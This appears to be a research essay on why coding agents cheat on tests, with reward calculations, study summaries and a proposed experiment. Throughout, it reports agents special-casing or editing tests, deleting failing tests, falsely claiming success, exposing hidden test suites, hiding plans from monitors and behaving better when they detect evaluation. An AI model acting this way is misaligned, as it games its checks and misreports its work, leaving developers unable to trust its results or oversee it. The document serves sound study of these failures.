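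The agent can also leave the problem unsolved and report success. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted a failing one and reported that it had converted the tests. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so it had not forgotten it. Players in the word game did something similar when they made eight words and ticked the box for nine.

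### What the reward teaches

Developers train coding agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely. A model can learn special-casing this way without feeling tempted, as long as it occasionally tries it and scores well.

Suppose a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all 20 tests and 0 otherwise, so passing 19 earns no more than passing none. In 100 attempts that have reached 19 tests, the agent looks for a real fix in 80 and special-cases the last test in the other 20. It finds a real fix 30% of the time, so 24 of the 80 succeed. Special-casing works 95% of the time, so 19 of the 20 succeed. The average reward is 0.43. Looking for a real fix earns 0.13 less than that and special-casing earns 0.52 more, so training makes special-casing more common,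 even though most of the successful programs contain real fixes.

The table gives the expected reward under this rule and two alternatives. It assumes that a failed fix leaves the other 19 tests passing.

| Reward | Stop at 19 tests | Look for a real fix | Special-case the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, visible tests only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| One twentieth for each visible test passed | 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.9975 |
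| All or nothing, with held-out tests that catch 90% of special cases | 0 | 0.30 | 0.095 |

Partial credit reduces the advantage of special-casing over a real fix from 0.65 to about 0.03. But every faked pass still earns something, as every faked unit does under linear pay for people, and an agent that special-cased all 20 tests would earn the full reward.

Partial credit may not make the last test matter any less. Some common training methods subtract the average score from each attempt's score, then divide by the spread of scores on that task. If every attempt passes either 19 or all 20 tests, partial credit shrinks these differences and the spread by the same factor, so the model learns exactly what it would have learned from the all-or-nothing reward. With these methods, partial credit makes the last test matter less only if some attempts pass far fewer than 19 tests.

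Held-out tests work better in this example because they make a real fix score higher on average than a special case. The hardest tasks need the most thorough held-out tests. If a real fix works 30% of the time, the tests have to catch at least 68% of special cases to give it the higher average score, and if it works only 5% of the time, they have to catch about 95%. *Coding or Cheating?* found that agents rarely tried to cheat on easy problems and that more models tried on harder ones, which is consistent with this calculation.

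If the agent has no chance of finding a real fix, special-casing still earns 0.095 on average, while honest failure earns nothing. A developer could subtract one point whenever the tests catch a special case, which would lower the expected reward for special-casing to −0.76. But a penalty works only on cheating the developer detects. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes evidence that penalising models for what they write in their reasoning can teach them to hide their plans and keep cheating.

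Held-out tests also have to stay hidden from the agent. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden test suite.

### Evidence from training experiments

A July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of OpenAI's model o3 on invented documents. According to one set, the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise not to edit a file, although finishing the task required editing it.

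*当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reports that a late-training version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that followed the leaders' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. Rogero adds that o3 favoured the grader more as training progressed, which is better evidence that training caused the preference than the 87% alone.

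Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. Once the model learned to cheat, it became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. These behaviours did not increase in a comparison run on the same tasks where the researchers penalised cheating, so practice at coding was not the cause. Because the researchers had told the model about the cheats, the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would discover them unaided.

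Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better. Rogero notes that this method has known gaps and that researchers poorly understand why it works. One possible reason is that a model allowed to take shortcuts does not learn to disobey instructions by taking them.

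### Rates in current models

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counts cases where an agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. The table includes some results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

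| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are too large to be chance, at least between the top and bottom of the table, but these rates don't measure special-casing. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent could be careful with other teams' files and still fake the last failing test.

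The two Claude models that tie in this table differ on HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark that puts agents in environments with a tempting shortcut. peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

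This comparison comes from a few days' work on one environment, so it is only tentative evidence that Fable 5.2 cheats less when it knows it is being tested. If it does, low cheating rates on benchmarks may understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. Anthropic's own audit of the related model Mythos 5.2 points to the same problem. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal signs suggested that treating the situation as a test had affected one of the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

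Researchers can also miss cheating in work they are examining. peralice at first mistook some of Fable 5.2's cheating for a fault in the grader, because the model had described its solution using numbers slightly different from those in its code. Efroni (2026) argues in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges are both unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts whose use software can detect. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted shortcuts, though an agent might find others.

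In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same software tasks. METR uses these tasks to estimate the length of job a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the job takes a skilled person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

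The same month, the coding-software company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as having found a known solution rather than worked one out. Held-out tests would not catch this, since a copied solution normally works.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers coding problems that the model could not solve honestly. According to the online notes *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, or 37.5% when told not to. These rates should be higher than in ordinary work because the agents had no honest way to earn the reward. In METR's tests in February and March, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a benchmark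 called MirrorCode.

In 2025, METR found that a model cheated in 80% of its runs on one task, then tried changing the prompt. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, fell to 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack, and rose to 95% when it asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. These figures are all multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 runs for each prompt, so chance could easily explain the differences.

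These results differ too much to show whether cheating is becoming more common. Rogero finds mixed evidence even within studies that gave several models the same tasks. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The SpecBench benchmark found that more capable models cheated less.

### Where the comparison with people may fail

A coding agent that has to pass every test faces a cutoff as sharp as a nine-word goal or a zero-profit threshold. It also produces the work that others will judge, and a shortcut often takes less work than a real solution. The comparison with people is less certain in other respects.

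Players in the word game knew that a false claim was a lie, but an agent told only to make the tests pass may have no clear instruction against special-casing. Explicit rules reduce cheating, though most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks and checked every run for cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% without a rule to 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more when the prompt forbade it. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the cheating, but not all of it.

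In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes and often described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This resembles how a player in a word game might decide that a doubtful word should count, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused its behaviour.

Agents also give false accounts of what they did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of its 475 runs. The institute warned that this behaviour does not imply a human-like intention to deceive.

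Reputation is another difference between people and agents. A salesperson caught inflating a report may lose customers or a job, whereas an agent often starts its next task with no record of the last one. Agents that share records are more like colleagues. In an experiment by Vaid's team, described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 94% of agents broke the rules after seeing another agent's shortcut that the system had accepted, compared with 4% when the shared records contained only legitimate work. Because the choice of records caused this difference, the experiment is stronger evidence that cheating spreads through a group than the customs of New York's school departments are.

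Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy other agents' shortcuts. It identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a shortcut accepted. Rejecting shortcuts did not always stop other models from using them. In another of Vaid's experiments, 59 of 172 agents broke the rules even though a reviewing AI turned down almost every improper solution.

Guilt is the hardest part of the comparison because the first view depends on guilt growing with the size of the lie. Training a model to be honest might have a similar effect, but the reward calculation contains nothing like guilt. The closest substitute is effort, since an agent with one failing test needs one special case and an agent with 20 may need 20. But an agent that can read the expected answers can write the other 19 with little extra work. Unless a longer list of special cases is more likely to be caught, the size of the shortfall may affect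 an agent's cheating much less than a person's.

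## Do coding agents cheat more when few tests remain?

An agent with an all-or-nothing reward gets nothing whether it fails one test or fifteen. It may or may not be more likely to cheat when only one test is failing, depending on why agents cheat.

Training may have rewarded agents for cheating more when few tests remain. In the 20-test program from the previous section, an honest fix works 30% of the time and each special case works 95% of the time. The table shows how much more reward special-casing earns on average than looking for an honest fix, if a successful honest fix repairs every failing test.

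| Failing tests | All-or-nothing reward | One twentieth for each test passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, cheating has the largest advantage when one test remains, because each extra test is another chance for a special case to go wrong. Under partial credit, the advantage is larger when more tests remain, because an agent with fifteen failing tests has more credit to gain than an agent with one. If a single trick passes all the failing tests, its advantage under the all-or-nothing reward is 0.65 however many tests are failing.

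Agents may also have learned from people to cheat when they are close to a goal. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many people justifying rounding up a near miss. An agent that copied this pattern would cheat most when it had one test left to pass, even if faking fifteen were just as easy as faking one.

A third possibility is that agents cheat when they can find no honest way to succeed, however many tests are failing. In ordinary records this could look like a near-miss effect, because the last test still failing is often the hardest. Suppose 200 agents have one failing test, and 150 of them face a bug they can't fix. Another 200 have ten failing tests, and only 50 of them face such a bug. If agents cheat in 40% of the cases with such a bug and 4% of the others, 31% of the agents with one failing test cheat, compared with 13% of those with ten, even though the number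 of failing tests doesn't affect what any agent does.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies the number of failing tests and counts how often agents cheat. Researchers have instead varied how hard the task is and whether it can be solved honestly, and have studied what happens inside a model as its attempts fail.

### Tasks with one impossible test

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They took 103 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 bug fixes for real software from SWE-bench, then had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the task descriptions. They told agents not to change the tests, and to stop if they found one that was wrong. An agent that follows the description must fail, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

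Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes one expected answer, so a function that should return 2, for example, now has to return 3. The conflicting version keeps the original check and adds a contradictory one, so the same input has to produce both 2 and 3.

Zhong and colleagues tested eight models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1; and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off bug fixes and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

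A correct solution fails exactly one check in both the one-off and conflicting versions, so the gap between 76% and 54% doesn't show whether agents cheat more when fewer tests remain. ImpossibleBench shows how often agents cheat after a near miss, but it has no comparison group of agents further from passing.

A more likely reason for the gap is that the one-off version is easier to cheat on. An agent can pass it by returning the wrong answer for one input, and may even take the test as evidence of what the user wanted. The conflicting version requires two different answers for the same input, which no ordinary function can return. To pass it, some agents edited the test. Others counted how often the test called the function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once returned an object that it had programmed to count as equal to any text.

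The table shows how the cheating rate on the conflicting bug fixes changed with the instructions.

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions and a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | Much smaller fall |

In the last column, an agent that found an error in the task could submit a phrase that asked for human help and ended the run. Otherwise, it received feedback on each failed submission and had to continue. Giving OpenAI's models this way out of an impossible task removed most of their cheating, which fits the hopelessness explanation. If being one test short were itself the temptation, the way out should have mattered less. But the offer also reminded agents that the task might contain an error, which could have reduced cheating done for any of the three reasons.

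Cheating was more common on bug fixes that were easy in their original form. This is the closest ImpossibleBench comes to comparing agents with few failing tests left and agents with many. An agent that quickly repairs an easy bug is left with one failing test, while an agent working on a hard bug may still be failing several when its turns run out. But the agent with the easy bug also has more turns left and understands the code better. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the code even to take a shortcut, which would explain the result without any effect from the number of failing tests.

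### Harder tasks

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) made puzzle games harder while leaving the same shortcuts available. Five models played three games, with access to files that contained the hidden solution and a bug they could exploit. To raise the difficulty, the researchers allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more. In most combinations of model and game, cheating rose steadily over five levels of difficulty.

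The researchers set the difficulty, so differences between naturally occurring easy and hard tasks cannot explain this result. But hopelessness and training rewards would each produce it, since a lower chance of honest success makes cheating relatively more rewarding. Harder games can also last longer, which gives a model more time to find the hidden solution. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row, they often needed several games to find it. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough.

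Threats had surprisingly little effect. When Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be replaced if they lost, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less. In *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, four models given a simple sorting task often cheated when it was impossible, even if the prompt forbade cheating. Many acknowledged that they were acting dishonestly to avoid failing.

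One result seems to contradict the hopelessness explanation. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents built prediction models for datasets that contained planted shortcuts. One dataset had no real pattern, so an honest agent could do no better than chance. AI judges classified 16.3% of the solutions to this task as cheating, compared with 72.5% and 82.5% for two tasks in which information had leaked between the training and test data.

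Much of this difference may come from the judges' instructions. On the hopeless task, agents often read the test answers and used them to choose between models. Under the instructions, this alone did not count as cheating if the submitted solution didn't incorporate the leaked answers and scored near chance on held-out data. An agent could therefore try to cheat, gain nothing from it, and be judged honest.

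Studies of large or ambiguous tasks have a similar problem. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much worse programs do on held-out tests than on visible ones, and this gap grows with the size of the program. Some of the gap may come from special-casing, but it can also arise without cheating, when an agent writes parts that work separately but fail together. In *EvilGenie* (2025), cheating was far more common on nine problems with ambiguous descriptions than on 145 clear ones, though nine problems are too few to show much. An agent that misreads an ambiguous description may fail the tests repeatedly without knowing why, which could contribute to hopelessness.

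Agents also make false claims when they are far from a cutoff. *CausalGame* (2026) describes 39 sessions in which an agent declared success although its design had clearly missed the required score. Some designs scored near 50% when they needed 75%. In one case the agent announced success before seeing the final result, so it may have been overconfident rather than lying. To compare near and distant misses, we would also need to know how many agents at each distance admitted failure.

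### Repeated failure and desperation

An agent with one test left may have failed to fix it many times, so an effect of repeated failure could be mistaken for an effect of distance from the goal. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting bug fixes from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But the rate could also rise simply because agents have more chances to cheat. An agent that cheats on 5% of its submissions, regardless of earlier results, will cheat at least once in about 40% of runs with ten submissions. The rise was also small, so most of the cheating did not depend on being able to submit again.

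Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for a cause inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is a pattern called a direction. Researchers can add a direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model works. They call this steering.

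Steering the model with these directions changed how often it cheated on tests. In one test described in Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, the model began to cheat when the researchers increased the desperation pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns functional emotions and stress that their presence does not imply that the model feels anything.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, studied repeated failure more directly in three openly available models. They had each model write stories in which everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, were going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions banned emotional words. The difference in activations between the two kinds of story gave a direction that they call task badness.

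The models then read a message saying how many times a fix had failed and how many seconds the test run had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures and levelled off at about ten. The number of seconds had no comparable effect. This is good evidence that the direction tracks reported failures rather than just large numbers. But the experiment varied the number of failed attempts rather than the number of failing tests, and it measured activations, not cheating.

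In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness also rose before real cheating on ImpossibleBench. Over the ten turns before the agent first edited a test, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations, compared with a rise of 0.2 percentage points in runs without cheating. The model did not cheat at a fixed level of task badness, since 73% of the honest runs reached the level at which other runs turned to cheating. Task badness fell to 0.8% after the cheating but was still 5.6% at the end of the honest runs.

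To test whether the state causes cheating, the researchers subtracted different directions, at the same strength, while Qwen worked on one impossible bug fix.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

With less task badness, Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other. In the runs where it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. Recognising that a task is impossible is therefore not enough to make this model cheat. How soon it gives up on honest attempts also seems to matter. Some of the effect may not be specific to task badness, because the nostalgia direction also lowered the cheating rate, by 14 points, although a random direction left it unchanged.

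Subtracting twice as much eliminated this cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it led the agent to say repeatedly that a test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed. A developer who counted only edited tests would have missed these false reports.

The results differed between models. In Gemma-4-31B, adding task badness raised cheating on ImpossibleBench from 42% to 56%, and subtracting it lowered cheating to 20%. Changing it had no effect on another benchmark, where the rules did not clearly forbid the shortcut. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it produced no increase, and task badness was as high in honest runs that failed as in runs that cheated. In Qwen, the amounts added or subtracted were about ten times the natural rise before it cheats, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think task badness probably accounts for only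 part of naturally occurring cheating.

These findings do not suggest that agents are especially likely to cheat when they are close to passing. If task badness depends on how the work is going, it should be lower for an agent that has cut its failing tests from fifteen to one than for an agent stuck at fifteen. Cheating would then be less common near the cutoff, at least until the agent had failed many times to fix the last test.

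Researchers disagree about whether any of these directions represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that a story about a desperate person also describes a desperate situation, so the direction may represent the situation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) adds that much simpler software, which gives each word a fixed set of numbers and averages them across the text, can often recognise the text's emotion even without the emotional words. This is a good reason not to treat recognition as proof that a model has a concept of emotion, but it does not explain why steering affects cheating.

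Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting task badness into a part that overlaps with 53 emotion directions and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part lowered Qwen's cheating rate to 33%, and subtracting the remainder lowered it to 70%. The emotional part seems to matter more, which somewhat supports the idea that models have learned a human pattern. But the pattern is more like giving up after repeated failure than being tempted by a narrow miss.

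### Results that just miss significance

An agent that analyses data can also face a cutoff, at a p-value of 0.05. Several studies show that what a user wants can change an agent's analysis, but none of them compares results that just miss the cutoff with results that miss it by a lot.

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models an invented dataset in which hospitals raised some prices after a merger. In some requests they asked the model to determine the merger's effect on prices, and in others they said the user wanted to show that prices had risen, or that they had not. When the user wanted to show no rise, the estimates moved towards zero, especially in several of the models that had been most accurate when the request was neutral. Every model saw the same data, so the experiment varied the pressure on the models but not how close the result was to statistical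 significance.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), the researchers told agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs with this instruction, compared with 2 of 20 without it. With the instruction, it stated an explicit rule in fewer plans (8 rather than 11), but it seldom relaxed a rule it had already stated. In one run, it stretched its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. This is the closest example to lying about a near miss, but one run is weak evidence.

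Such searches can be hard to spot from the final report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different personas reached different conclusions from the same data, and neither human nor AI reviewers found major errors in their methods. In the model by Cai, Pernoud and Xu, researchers manipulate results that narrowly miss the threshold, because results further away take more searching to change. An agent can try hundreds of analyses with little effort, so it may manipulate results much further from the threshold and leave a smaller spike just beyond it.

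Researchers could test this by giving agents datasets in which the planned analysis produces a p-value of either 0.06 or 0.30. They would first need to run all the reasonable alternative analyses themselves and choose datasets in which the same number of them give significant results. Otherwise, an agent starting at 0.06 might cheat more often only because it found a significant result sooner.

### An experiment with 1 or 15 failing tests

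In a coding experiment, researchers can run the same model repeatedly on the same program and change only how many tests fail, so they don't need to compare different players as in the word games.

They could start with 100 small programs, each with one bug and 20 visible tests. In the February function from the previous section, the bug affects years such as 1900 and 2100. The same missing line of code can make one test fail or 15, depending on how many tests use such years. More failures might make the bug easier to identify, so the task description should list the same 15 wrong answers in the one-failure and 15-failure versions.

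Cheating also has to be equally easy however many tests remain. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used some tasks in which a forbidden function returned the right answer. The experiment could include a similar function that supplies the answers to every visible test, so that an agent could fake one test or 15 with a single line of code. The researchers could record each use of the function, make the test files read-only and check the agent's code for special cases.

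Half the runs would reward the agent only for passing all 20 tests, and the other half would give one twentieth of the reward for each test passed. Telling an agent the reward rule shows only how it responds to that information. To study what training teaches, the researchers would have to train copies of the same model under the two rules, using tasks in which the number of tests left to pass varies widely.

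Held-out tests would check the finished program on years that the forbidden function does not cover, and the record of the agent's actions would help distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. The researchers should also compare the agent's final message with the test results, in case the agent leaves the bug alone but claims to have fixed it.

The explanations predict different patterns of cheating:

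| Explanation | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Training makes agents respond to expected reward | Equally common with 1 and 15 tests failing | More common with 15 failing |
| Near misses tempt agents as they tempt people | More common with 1 failing | More common with 1 failing, if the agent still aims to pass every test |
| Agents cheat when honest success looks impossible | Equally common with 1 and 15 failing | Equally common with 1 and 15 failing |

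Another set of runs could leave out the forbidden function, so that an agent would have to write a separate special case for each failing test to cheat. If agents cheated more with one failing test than with 15 in these runs but not in the others, the likely reason would be that one test is easier to fake.

To test whether hopelessness drives cheating, the researchers could put the bug in a locked component that the agent may not change or work around, so that the only honest option is to report the problem. If hopelessness is the cause, the cheating rate should rise sharply whether 1 test or 15 are failing. An agent that tries to maximize expected reward should also cheat more, because honest work can no longer succeed, but under partial credit it should still cheat more with 15 tests failing than with 1.

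Some runs could start from a record of either 2 or 12 failed attempts at the same bug. This would show whether repeated failure increases cheating when the number of failing tests stays the same. In open models, researchers could also measure task badness at each shortfall to see whether a near miss raises or lowers it.

With about 300 runs in each condition, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between cheating rates of 20% and 30%. They would need somewhat more runs if those on the same program tend to have similar results. They should include several models, since Qwen and GPT-OSS differ in how cheating relates to failure. They should also vary how obvious the shortcut is, because a function that returns forbidden answers may reveal that the task is a test, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less in one environment when the prompt said it was a test.
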